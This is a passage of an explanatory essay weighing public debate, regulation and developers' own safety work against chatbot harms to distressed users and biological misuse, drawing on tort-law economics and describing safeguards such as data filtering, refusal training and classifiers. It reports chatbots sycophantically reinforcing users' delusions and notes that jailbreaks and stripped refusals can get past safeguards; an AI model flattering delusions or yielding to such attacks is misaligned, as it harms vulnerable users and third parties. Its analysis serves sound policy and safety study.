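# Who should guard against present-day AI harms: public debate, regulators or developers' own safety teams

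## Which harms and which safeguards are in question?

AI chatbots are programs that answer questions, write text and hold conversations in everyday language. The best known is ChatGPT, from OpenAI. More than one billion people use it each week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). Rivals include Claude, from Anthropic, and Gemini, from Google. Each chatbot runs on a model, a system that has learned to produce text by training on very large amounts of human writing. A company that trains and offers such a model is called a developer.

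Some people have come to harm while using AI products, and others could use them to harm someone else. Journalists, campaigners and outside researchers can expose a problem, governments and courts can order a company to deal with it, and the developer's own staff can change the product. People disagree about how much each group should do, partly because the harms differ so much.

Near-term harm is harm that AI systems in use today cause or could cause, as opposed to harm that would require more capable systems. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hoffmann (2025) drew on the AI Incident Database. This non-profit database contains more than 1,200 events in which AI or other algorithms hurt someone or nearly did. Hoffmann counts an event as AI harm only if there is a direct link between what the system did and the harm.

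Hoffmann also separates intentional from unintentional harm. In cases of misuse, a user intentionally causes harm with a system, against its developer's wishes. Errors and malfunctions cause harm that nobody intended. Many real cases fall in between, because a company may neglect a danger it could easily have foreseen. The database is also biased, as Hoffmann acknowledges. It depends on press reports, so it over-represents striking events and hardly captures harms that build up slowly, such as the effect of AI companions on human relationships.

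### A weapon and a conversation

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for help making a biological weapon, which spreads a disease or toxin on purpose. The danger depends on uplift, which is how much more the person can do with the chatbot than with search engines, textbooks and other available means. A chatbot would add a good deal if it could guide a beginner past the point where beginners usually fail, but little if it only repeated a textbook. The knowledge involved is often dual use, meaning it can serve medicine as well as weapons, so a vaccine researcher and an attacker may type nearly the same question. Developers try to separate the two with classifiers, small automated systems that scan requests or answers and block or reroute those they classify as dangerous.

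The other case is a user whose suicidal thoughts, delusions or dependence on the chatbot grow worse as they talk to it. Neither the user nor the company wants this. One suspected cause is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when the user is wrong or unwell. If someone believes that strangers are following him, the chatbot may treat the belief as reasonable and help him elaborate it. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, reported on an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced delusional beliefs, including dangerous ones. The analysis covered people who were already delusional, so it cannot show how often this happens among users in general.

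People in distress talk to chatbots every day, so a developer can change how its chatbot answers them and compare thousands of conversations before and after. No one can learn from experience in the same way whether a filter prevents help with biological weapons, because such help would be rare and could be catastrophic.

These harms also differ in the user's intent and in who gets hurt. An attacker has a reason to disguise the request, split it into innocent-looking parts or try another company's model. Most people in distress are not trying to defeat a safeguard, although some may present their own situation as fiction. A biological attack would mostly hurt third parties, who never chose to use the chatbot and cannot complain about it beforehand. When a chatbot worsens a user's illness, the user or the family can complain, talk to a reporter or sue.

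Harms also differ in who can see them coming. The public may not notice preparations for a biological attack until people fall ill. The developer may have records of the attacker's requests, but these can look like ordinary research, and the developer has no record if the model runs on the attacker's own computer. Suicidal thoughts and delusions often appear openly in chat logs, and sometimes only there. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend, and who later died.

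A record in a log helps only if someone reads it or software recognises what it contains. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of messages. Even a request that someone does read can look harmless without the context of an earlier conversation, as OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains. People outside the company usually cannot read these conversations. Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of the public's ignorance about AI's effects on mental health to deliberate secrecy by the large technology companies.

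### How many users show signs of distress?

OpenAI, which has the conversation logs, estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) what share of weekly ChatGPT users show certain signs in their conversations. Psychosis means a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and mania means abnormally high mood and energy. The right-hand column applies each share to one billion weekly users.

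| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700,000 |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.5 million |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.5 million |

OpenAI noted that some users show more than one sign, so adding the rows would count those users more than once. The total for a billion users would lie between 1.5 million, if the groups overlap completely, and 3.7 million, if they do not overlap at all. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly figure, since many of the same people will return week after week.

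The shares are uncertain. OpenAI called them an initial analysis, warned that they might change materially as its methods improved, and gave no margin of error. It compared the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose one person in 10,000 has the disease and the test is right 99% of the time, for the sick and the healthy alike. Among a million people, the test would flag 99 of the 100 who are sick, but it would also flag 9,999 who are healthy, so only about one in a hundred of the people flagged would be sick. A system that looks for rare signs of crisis in chats has the same problem. If it catches most of the real cases, it will also raise some false alarms, and a small change in its settings can change the estimate a lot.

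In May 2026 OpenAI described the high-risk cases as uncommon but did not update the 2025 shares. Applying those shares to the audience of late 2026 therefore assumes that users' behaviour has stayed the same even though the audience has grown and the models have changed. In October 2026 the company released figures on teenagers. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reported that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch. That figure measures heavy use, which does not necessarily mean a user is unwell.

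Seeking mental health support from AI is also far more common than being in crisis. Bodner, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support*, estimated that 27% of AI users do this. That estimate is a rough guess at best, since the figures in the reports they reviewed ranged from 3% to 70%. The range is so wide largely because researchers use different kinds of data and disagree on what to count.

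A sign of distress in a conversation does not show that the chatbot caused harm. Any group of a billion people includes many who are suicidal or psychotic, and some of them would use ChatGPT regardless of its effect on them. The conversation may have made a given person worse, made no difference, or helped. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot, or who used one that answered differently. OpenAI's estimates do not include such a comparison.

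Hospital cases come closer to showing harm, but they don't establish that chatbots caused it. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reported that 61% of the cases that one large medical center linked to chatbots involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. Chatbots may be especially dangerous to people at that stage, but some of these patients may also have already been falling ill and started having long conversations with a chatbot as a result. The percentage doesn't show how many of them would have stayed well without the chatbot.

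The estimates still have some use. If chatbots worsened the condition of 1% of the 1.5 million people in the suicide row, that would be 15,000 people in a week. The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody has published the real figure, and the size of the problem depends on it.

### Who can act, and with what powers

Public debate includes journalism, campaigns, user complaints, whistleblowing and tests that outsiders publish. Participants can embarrass a company, warn its customers and supply evidence to others, but they cannot compel it to act. In October 2026, for example, the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* rated OpenAI's new service for teenagers "Unacceptable Risk". The institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It called on OpenAI to pause marketing the product, but OpenAI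 had no legal duty to do so.

Regulatory oversight is action backed by government. Legislators write rules, regulators enforce them, and courts can award damages or order a company to change what it does. In the United States, each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, can investigate and sue companies. The Associated Press's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported that several states had sent OpenAI a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony, as part of an investigation into users' safety. Journalists cannot compel a company to hand over such documents, so they depend on leaks. A government's powers stop at its borders, however, and legislation and lawsuits can take years.

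Internal engineering is what a developer does to its own models and products to prevent harm. It covers training, filters, monitoring and access rules such as trusted access, which limits sensitive capabilities to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. A developer can also act against individual users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* lists closing accounts, stopping the same person from opening new ones, investigating serious cases and, where appropriate, referring them to the police. No outsider can see as much or intervene as quickly. But a developer controls only its own products, and unless a law or court says otherwise, it decides how much to spend on safety and what to tell the public.

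External scrutiny is examination and pressure from outside the developer, and it consists of public debate and regulatory oversight. Where a case seems to fit two categories, the deciding factor is whose authority backs the action. A family's lawsuit over a user's death counts as regulatory oversight because a judge can issue binding orders. Government testing bodies also count because they work for the state and report to it, even though some, such as the UK AI Security Institute, have relied on developers to grant access voluntarily.

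Non-profit testers count as public debate, even when a developer cooperates with them. Transluce, a non-profit research group, signed legal agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for a study of mental-health conversations that it published in August 2026. The agreements gave Transluce better access but no authority over the companies. Its study is an independent evaluation, meaning a model test designed and published by an organisation other than the developer. The more than 170 clinicians who helped OpenAI with its 2025 changes were also outsiders, but their work counts as internal engineering because OpenAI decided what to do with their advice.

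### What "effective" can mean

People who say that a safeguard or a campaign "worked" may mean quite different things. Three steps, each harder to establish than the one before, separate them:

1. A company changed something, such as a rule, a feature or a model.
2. A model behaves better in tests.
3. Fewer people are hurt.

Success at one step does not guarantee success at the next. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it promised to notify parents about dangerous chats, a change at step 1. Testers from the Youth AI Safety Institute then wrote openly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no alert arrived.

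Transluce's study provides evidence at step 2. In it, 157 simulated users held more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions, and automated judges scored the replies. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for three older models. This is a large improvement in the models' behaviour, but because the users were simulated, the study cannot show whether fewer real people became ill.

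OpenAI announced its teen service about two months after news of the states' subpoena, but the timing alone doesn't show who deserves the credit. The subpoena or press coverage may have prompted the service, or the company's engineers may have planned it long before.

Evidence at step 3 is possible in principle for mental health, because suicides and psychotic episodes are common enough to count and researchers could compare people who used different versions of a chatbot. Such evidence may never exist for biological weapons, because attacks are so rare that most people would expect none in a given year, even without the filters. The case for any biological safeguard therefore has to rest almost entirely on tests.

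## How can one decide who should guard against a harm?

Lawyers and economists worked on this question for car crashes, factory smoke and nuclear power stations long before chatbots existed. Posner recalls in *The Costs of Accidents: A Reassessment* that economists once thought the only economic question about accidents was how best to compensate the victims. Around 1960, the economist Ronald Coase and the law professor Guido Calabresi began to ask how legal rules could reduce the harm itself. Calabresi gave his answer in his 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book in fifty years on the theory of tort law, the law under which injured people sue whoever hurt them.

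### The least-cost avoider

Calabresi wanted to minimize the combined cost of accidents and precautions, which means accepting some accidents that would cost more to prevent than to suffer. He proposed to put the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Lawyers call this party the cheapest cost avoider, or least-cost avoider. If it has to pay for the harm, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm prevented.

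Suppose a factory's smoke does $100,000 of damage a year to nearby laundries. A filter would cost the factory $20,000, and drying the washing indoors would cost the laundries $50,000. The factory is the least-cost avoider because it can prevent the damage for less, and it will fit the filter if it must pay for the damage. If the laundries must bear the damage, they might still pay the factory to fit a filter, because that is cheaper than drying indoors. Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, accept that if bargaining cost nothing and everyone had perfect knowledge, people would reach an efficient result whoever initially bore the cost. They add that nobody assumes these conditions hold in practice. The people whom a future biological attack would kill do not know they would be its victims, so they cannot bargain with an AI developer.

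It is often unclear who the least-cost avoider is. Calabresi and Melamed say the cost should then go to whoever can most easily correct the mistake if it falls on the wrong party, by finding the party that could prevent the harm cheaply and paying or persuading it to act. Because such bargains often fail, they say, officials may do better to order a solution directly.

Calabresi and Melamed want the cost of a harm to fall on someone who can make an informed choice about benefits and dangers. A distressed user can easily close the chat window, but one with delusions may not see the danger at all. Relatives and doctors might see it, but only if they know about the conversations, and Sophie Rottenberg's therapist and parents did not. The developer can change the model's replies for every user at once, which probably makes it the least-cost avoider for most conversations, even if an attentive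 friend could do more for one particular person.

An attacker could prevent the harm from a biological weapon by not attacking, but someone willing to kill thousands of people is unlikely to be deterred by having to pay damages, so others have to prevent the attack. A developer can block dangerous requests, a company that sells synthetic DNA can check its orders, and the police can watch people they already suspect. Which of them can stop an attacker with the least effort and expense depends on the attacker's route. A developer's filters can't stop someone who runs a downloaded model at home, but a DNA supplier may still detect that person when they place an order.

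Calabresi and Melamed list efficiency, the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice as grounds for deciding who should bear a cost. Someone could therefore reject a rule that leaves sick users to bear their own losses, even if an economist had shown it to be the cheapest option.

### Lawsuits or safety rules?

Once a government has decided who should prevent a harm, it needs a way to make them do it. The economist Steven Shavell compared two ways, liability and safety regulation. Under liability, people who suffer harm can sue, and the prospect of paying them makes a company careful. Under safety regulation, officials require certain precautions in advance, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Both are forms of regulatory oversight, but liability leaves the choice of safeguards to the company's own engineers.

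Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, which appeared in a journal the following year, proposed four tests for choosing between them:

- Does the company or the government know more about the risk?
- Could the company pay in full for the harm?
- Might the company escape a lawsuit?
- What does each system cost to run?

Shavell concluded that existing practice was broadly sensible. The law left ordinary accidents mainly to lawsuits, while officials directly controlled many activities that seriously threatened health or the environment.

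#### Who knows more?

If the company understands the risk better than officials do, it makes sense to let the company choose its precautions and pay for its mistakes. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows that a regulator that cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones has to set one standard for all, and the best one suits a firm of average risk. The safer firms then spend too much on precautions and the more dangerous ones too little. A single standard for chatbots would have the same defect, since a homework helper and a companion app for lonely adults need different safeguards.

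For mental health harms, the developer's access to the conversations is a reason to hold it liable, but it cannot see what happens after the user logs off. Families and hospitals learn that, and clinicians know more than the developer about which replies are likely to make a patient worse.

Knowledge about biological weapons is more divided between developers and governments. The developer knows what its model can do and what people have asked it. Governments may know more about who is planning an attack and at which step earlier attackers failed, and may keep this secret. Shavell extended his model to a similar case, where only the regulator knows one part of the risk. If companies underestimate that part, they take too little care, and a safety rule can correct the error.

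Writers disagree about how far to trust developers' knowledge. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developers are far better placed than regulators to balance safety against innovation. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil therefore proposes to make them pay for harm and let them choose how to prevent it. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a centre for free-speech law at Columbia University, accepts that developers' expertise is necessary but not that it is enough. The essay argues that companies lack independence and that their internal routines can screen out information about risk that a regulator needs. Weil's argument is stronger on how to build a filter than on how much danger the public should accept, because engineers have no special knowledge of the latter.

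#### Could the company escape a lawsuit?

Shavell argues that a company might never face a suit because nobody can trace the harm to its source, or because the harm is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. The first reason could easily apply to a biological attack. Investigators might never learn that the attacker had used a chatbot, or might find that he had used three chatbots and several textbooks. Weil adds that a large enough catastrophe might leave no working courts. The chance that a company will escape suit is therefore a strong reason to regulate before any harm occurs.

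For mental health, who should guard against a harm depends on how serious it is. When someone dies, the family may find a transcript and use it as evidence against the company that made the chatbot. A user who has become lonelier or more dependent probably won't sue, and may not blame the chatbot. Lawsuits can therefore pressure a developer over deaths and psychotic episodes while doing little about milder harm to far more people.

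#### What does each system cost to run?

According to Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the main costs of liability are lawyers' fees, the time of the people involved and the running of the courts. These costs arise only when someone sues, whereas a regulator has to pay its staff every year, even when nothing goes wrong.

Liability usually has the advantage of costing little when no one brings a case. This matters less for biological weapons, because the savings would last only until an attack led to lawsuits. Only a few developers offer the most capable models, so a government can test those models with a modest staff. Mental health cases could be numerous, and each may need experts to reconstruct a person's medical history. A general rule, such as a duty to show a crisis line when a user mentions suicide, might cost less than thousands of separate trials. But officials would find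 it much harder to write a rule about how a chatbot should respond to a delusion over several weeks.

### When a company cannot pay

Shavell's remaining test is whether the company can pay for the harm it causes. A company is "judgment proof" when it cannot pay in full what a court says it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause a $100,000 accident. He can lose only $30,000, so he takes no more care than if the damage were $30,000. Similarly, an electric utility with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. It may build a plant that should not exist and then spend too little on making it safe.

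Shavell's 1983 model puts this problem and the chance of escaping suit into one formula. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* the harm if an accident happens. Society does best when the company chooses *x* to make this sum as small as possible:

*x + p(x) × h*

The company, however, looks only at its own costs. If *q* is the chance that someone sues successfully and *y* is everything the company owns, it minimises this instead:

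*x + p(x) × q × (h or y, whichever is smaller)*

Some invented figures show how the formula's results differ for the two harms. If a developer worth $100 billion causes $10 million of harm to a user, and the family has a 20% chance of suing and winning, the developer will treat the harm as if it were $2 million, a fifth of its true size. If the same developer's model contributes to an attack that does $1 trillion of damage, and the chance of a successful suit is 50%, the developer will treat the harm as if it were $50 billion, a twentieth of its true size. In the mental health case, the whole shortfall comes from the low chance of a successful suit, so better evidence and easier access to courts could close it. In the biological case, even certain liability would leave nine-tenths of the harm unpaid, because the developer has only $100 billion to pay with.

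A smaller company may be unable to pay for much smaller harms. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots and had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users, declared bankruptcy in October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*.

Insurance solves only part of the problem. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of his premium would go on losses he would never have had to pay himself, so he might sensibly buy less cover, or none. Insurance also makes a company careful only if the insurer can tell how careful it is. Shavell notes that an insurer can check that a nuclear plant has a safety device but may not be able to tell how well the operators are trained. Similarly, an insurer of AI developers could probably confirm easily that a developer has a classifier, but would find it much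 harder to judge how many dangerous requests the classifier misses.

Weil proposes that when an AI system does limited harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages for the catastrophe that did not happen. The developer would then pay for the largest risks in instalments, while it still had the money. Weil acknowledges that this depends on how many such accidents precede each catastrophe. With 1,000, punitive damages could cover harm up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with only ten they would probably be too weak. The scheme is poorly suited to biological misuse, because a failed attempt may injure nobody and so leave no victim to sue.

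The United States took another approach to nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the industry must pay for a radioactive accident at the most insurance it can obtain. Victims can expect quick payment up to the cap, but the cap doesn't limit the damage. Congress paired the law with detailed safety rules, and Weil thinks the combination almost entirely stifled nuclear energy. If he is right, solving the judgment-proof problem with safety rules can mean losing much of the technology's benefit.

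### Why use several channels at once?

Economists call two safeguards substitutes if having more of one makes the other less useful, and complements if it makes the other more useful. Economists long treated lawsuits and safety rules as substitutes and advised governments to pick the cheaper one. Governments mostly ignored this advice. American drug companies, for instance, must test a new medicine before selling it, and patients can still sue them afterwards.

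Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, offered a reason why governments might be right. Their argument concerns negligence, the rule under which a company pays only if it took less care than the law required. (Under strict liability it pays however careful it was.) A company has to decide how careful to be before it knows where a court will draw the line. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show that the company's choice depends on how uncertain it is:

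- If the company knows almost exactly where the line will be, a little extra care makes it much less likely to lose in court. It therefore tends to do more than is worthwhile.
- If the line could be almost anywhere, a little extra care hardly changes its chances, and it may get away with doing too little. It therefore tends to do less than it should.

Kolstad and colleagues gave genetic engineering as their example of great uncertainty, because nobody could say at the time what precautions a court would expect for such a new technology. A chatbot company's duties to a user with delusions are probably just as unsettled. A safety rule that sets a minimum makes the company more careful, because it then knows that no court will accept less.

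The best minimum in this model is lower than the ideal level of care. If ten hours of testing were ideal, a rule requiring seven might be enough, because fear of a lawsuit would lead the company to add the other three. A rule requiring ten would push the company past the ideal. Where companies are already too cautious, any effective minimum makes matters worse. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, closed a gap in the original argument with one mild extra assumption.

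Shavell's model also favours using both tools in most cases, though its reason is that companies may escape suit or be unable to pay. But if the threat of a lawsuit is weak enough, liability adds nothing, and the safety rule has to require the full level of care by itself. Biological misuse looks close to that exception, so it would be a mistake to set a lenient rule there and rely on lawsuits for the rest. For mental health, where lawsuits have some force, a moderate minimum standard combined with liability makes more sense. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* reaches a similar conclusion for deaths and serious injuries, because money cannot fully compensate the victims.

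Some economists still see a case for letting safety regulation replace liability. Schwartzstein and Shleifer argue that when an innovation benefits society more than it benefits the innovator, the fear of lawsuits can deter useful activity. They conclude that a company that meets the safety standard should sometimes be exempt from liability and sometimes just pay lower damages. This is attractive if the standard is good, but a company that follows an outdated one has no legal reason to fix a danger its own staff have discovered.

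Voluntary standards can also acquire some legal force. Kierans and colleagues point out that American courts judge negligence by what was reasonable, which may require more than companies commonly do. In 1932 a court found the owners of a tugboat at fault for not carrying a working radio, even though many tugs had none, because a radio cost so little compared with the cargo. A court could likewise hold a developer to a published safety standard that no law requires it to follow. Weil expects less from negligence law. He notes that after a crash, a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the danger. He thinks a developer that had run the usual tests would probably escape liability even if its engineers knew the safeguards might fail.

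Public debate can strengthen both lawsuits and regulation. If a reporter shows that a chatbot encouraged someone's delusions, other families may recognise their own case and sue, which raises *q* in Shavell's formula. A regulator may also learn from the report where its rules are too weak.

#### The enforcement pyramid

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the American law professor Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite describe enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, where most of the work happens, the regulator persuades companies to correct their own problems. If a company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning, then fines, then prosecution, and at the top it can suspend or withdraw the company's licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down.

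On this view, self-regulation works because the regulator can impose sanctions if it fails. A company cooperates at the base partly because it knows that harsher penalties can follow, and the regulator rarely needs the harshest one as long as companies believe it would use it. Starting with punishment would waste money and teach well-meaning companies to hide their mistakes, while relying on persuasion alone would let less scrupulous companies do as they liked. Ayres and Braithwaite also wanted public-interest groups to have access to the regulator's information, so that they could object if officials grew too friendly with the industry.

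The pyramid suits mental health fairly well because failures are frequent enough for a regulator to notice them, ask for a change, check whether the replies have improved and impose a fine if they have not. With biological weapons, the first visible failure could be an attack, and a letter asking for changes would then come too late. The regulator would have to act on failed tests instead, and start with stronger measures further up the pyramid. The sanctions at the top may also not work for AI. Withdrawing a licence does not bring back a model that people have already downloaded, and a company may not believe that any government would switch off a service with a billion weekly users.

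### Where should the next effort go?

Suppose a developer's own safeguards stop 90% of 1,000 harmful attempts, leaving 100. If an outside check stops 60% of those, 40 get through. But if the outside check relies on the developer's information and so misses the same 100 attempts, all of them get through.

The table shows what different improvements would achieve.

| | Attempts that get through if the outside check has its own information | Attempts that get through if it misses the same cases |
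|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40 | 100 |
| Developer stops 91% instead of 90% | 36 | 90 |
| Outside check stops 61% instead of 60% | 39 | 100 |
| Developer stops 95% | 20 | 50 |
| Outside check stops 80% | 20 | 100 |

If the developer's filter and the outside check use separate information, raising the developer's success rate by one percentage point stops four more attempts, while raising the outside check's by one point stops only one more. The developer is therefore the better investment unless its extra point costs more than four times as much. It easily can, since a filter that already stops 90% of attempts may have only the hardest cases left. Halving the developer's failure rate, from 10% to 5%, has the same effect as halving the outside check's, from 40% to 20%.

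When both checks miss the same cases, making the outside check stricter achieves nothing. Giving the outside check its own information would stop 60 more attempts, more than any other change in the table. An outside tester who can examine the model directly, or a DNA seller who sees orders the developer never sees, may therefore be worth more than a larger team that reads the developer's reports.

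Two filters in a row are partly substitutes. If the developer stopped nothing, one extra percentage point from the outside check would catch ten attempts instead of one. But most outside scrutiny of chatbots does not intercept individual conversations. Courts and journalists can only pressure the developer to improve its safeguards, and that pressure is more effective when the developer has engineers who can do so. In this respect, external scrutiny and internal engineering are complements. If a lawsuit led the developer to stop 95% of attempts, it would indirectly prevent 20 harmful outcomes.

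The example treats all attempts alike, which is more reasonable for mental health than for weapons. If 40 distressed users receive a dangerous reply instead of 100, fewer people are at risk, but a determined attacker can keep trying. If each try had an independent 4% chance of success, 25 tries would give him about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Closing his account after the first few attempts might then do more good than a slightly better filter. An attacker clever enough to fool the developer is also more likely to fool the outside check, even when the two share no information.

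### Where the theory falls short

All these calculations need numbers that may not exist. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million a year and protects against an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. If it lowers the yearly chance of an attack by one in 1,000, it prevents $1 billion of expected harm a year, ten times its cost. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it prevents $10 million, a tenth of its cost. Experts could defend either figure, and no record of past attacks is long enough to show which is right.

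According to a summary of his work in *The Economics of Strict Liability*, the economist Mario Rizzo argued that when technology keeps changing, courts cannot reliably identify who could have avoided a harm at lower cost or measure the cost to society. He therefore rejected efficiency as a goal for tort law and preferred strict liability, which doesn't require courts to answer these questions. His conclusion has some appeal for AI, where a new model can change the risks within months. But strict liability does not reduce the largest biological risks, because it does not ensure that a company can pay for the damage.

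Safeguards can also fail together for reasons that are hard to see from outside. Kierans and colleagues warn that safety checks are largely done by developers or by evaluators hired to test the finished product. They compare this with Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, when formal procedures left room for "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts. Even honest testers can share a blind spot. The Knight essay notes that long conversations can weaken a chatbot's safety training, so if the developer and an outside tester both use short conversations, both may pass a model that fails after three hours. Researchers have tested ways to make auditors and inspectors in other industries more independent.

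Liability can also fail to prompt a precaution when several parties could prevent the same harm. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and prevents $2.4 million of damage. A company liable for all the damage would pay for the precaution. If a court would split liability equally among three companies, each would save only $800,000 by acting, so none would pay for the precaution alone. They could share the cost, but each has a reason to wait for the others. A chatbot's developer, the maker of an app built on it and the app store that distributes the app could face this problem over a user's death.

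Victims sometimes cannot sue every company that contributed to a harm. Weil describes a developer that publishes its methods and so helps its rivals catch up, which leads another company to rush out a careless product. The victims could sue the second company, but they could hardly sue the developer that published its methods. The Knight essay makes a related point about organisations that each look after their own part of a problem. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a flood-control system for $14.5 billion, although weak public services and other failing infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

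The essay concludes that governments should map everything that contributes to a harm before deciding who must act, and should draw on people outside the companies. That is sensible, but involving more people can also spread responsibility further. Under Calabresi and Melamed's advice for uncertain cases, a government can give the main duty to a party that may not be the least-cost avoider, as long as that party can bring in the others. For harm in a chatbot's conversations, that party would usually be the developer, which can set conditions for the apps that use its model. No company has comparable influence over everyone who might help or stop a biological attacker, so the government may have to coordinate them itself.

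## How well do developers' own safeguards stop biological misuse?

A developer can try to stop people from using its model to make a biological weapon by keeping dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to refuse, blocking individual requests, banning suspicious accounts, and limiting sensitive capabilities to people it has vetted. Nobody knows what share of attackers these safeguards stop, because nobody has a list of the dangerous requests that got through. The evidence comes from tests, developers' announcements and a handful of suspicious cases that Anthropic described in September 2026.

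*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 review by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, groups safeguards by where the developer intervenes. Data filtering and refusal training change the model itself, while monitoring and access control operate around it, on the developer's own service. GovAI also counts testing before release as a safeguard. Testing doesn't block anyone by itself, but it helps a developer decide whether to release a model and how strong its other safeguards must be.

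### Changing what the model knows and says

The first safeguard is data filtering. Before training, the developer uses keyword lists or a classifier to find and delete documents on subjects such as turning a germ into a weapon. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien summarises a joint study with researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford. Simple filtering seemed to work well at keeping unsafe knowledge out of a model, though O'Brien notes limitations and open questions. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the knowledge inside it, and O'Brien points out that people who have downloaded a model can easily remove its refusals. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly research digest, covers a method that filters individual words and word fragments, which works better than deleting whole documents.

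Much of the biological knowledge that developers might filter out of training data is dual use. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, warns in its list of biological safeguards that a developer can hardly find every dangerous document without also damaging the model's useful knowledge of biology. A model may also combine harmless facts into a dangerous answer. Filtering has no effect on scientific papers that the user supplies or that the model finds through a web search. Some developers have explored "unlearning", which tries to remove particular knowledge after training, but the Forum notes that people may be able to reverse it with modest effort.

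Refusal training makes a model less likely to give harmful answers. The developer collects example requests with good answers, including refusals of requests for help with weapons, and trains the model to imitate them. People or another AI system then compare different answers to the same request, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This safeguard costs little once the model is in use and covers every user. But the model can still produce harmful answers, and people keep finding prompts, known as jailbreaks, that elicit them. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update*, on an international review of the evidence, describes safeguards against misuse as improved but still fragile against sophisticated attacks.

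### How does a classifier draw the line?

Because a model may answer a request it should have refused, developers add classifiers. To build one, Anthropic first writes a set of rules, which it calls a constitution, for what to block and what to allow. A rule might allow a student to ask how vaccines work but block a request for help making a virus spread more easily. Developers then produce many examples of both kinds and train a small model to tell them apart. They test it on new examples, including deliberate attempts to fool it, and rewrite the rules or add examples where it fails.

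The classifier scores each piece of text by how likely it is to contain prohibited material, and the developer chooses the score at which blocking starts. Suppose users send a million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous. The figures below are invented, but any classifier that makes mistakes shows the same pattern.

| Where blocking starts | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
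|---|---|---|
| At a very low score | 1 | 600,000 |
| At a medium score | 5 | 90,000 |
| At a high score | 30 | 5,000 |

If a developer only moves the boundary, it gets fewer false positives but more misses, or the reverse. A better classifier can improve on the whole table. With clearer rules and more training examples, it might miss one dangerous request while blocking only 90,000 harmless ones. *AI Safety at the Frontier* highlights one such improvement, which combines classifiers with probes, simple detectors that read the main model's internal activity. This lowers the error rate and costs much less to run.

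Where the boundary should lie depends on what each mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that a request is dangerous, *H* the expected harm from answering a dangerous one, and *c* the loss to a harmless user whose request the developer blocks. Blocking is worthwhile when:

*p × H > (1 − p) × c*

If *H* is $1 million and a harmless user loses $1 worth of help, the developer should block any request with more than about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous, which would rule out a great deal of ordinary biology. If the user is a drug researcher who loses $1,000 worth of help, the threshold rises to about one in a thousand. A developer can also reduce *c* by sending the request to a weaker model instead of refusing it, so that a harmless user still gets an answer. The calculation's weak point is that nobody can estimate *H* with any confidence.

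### Watching accounts and vetting users

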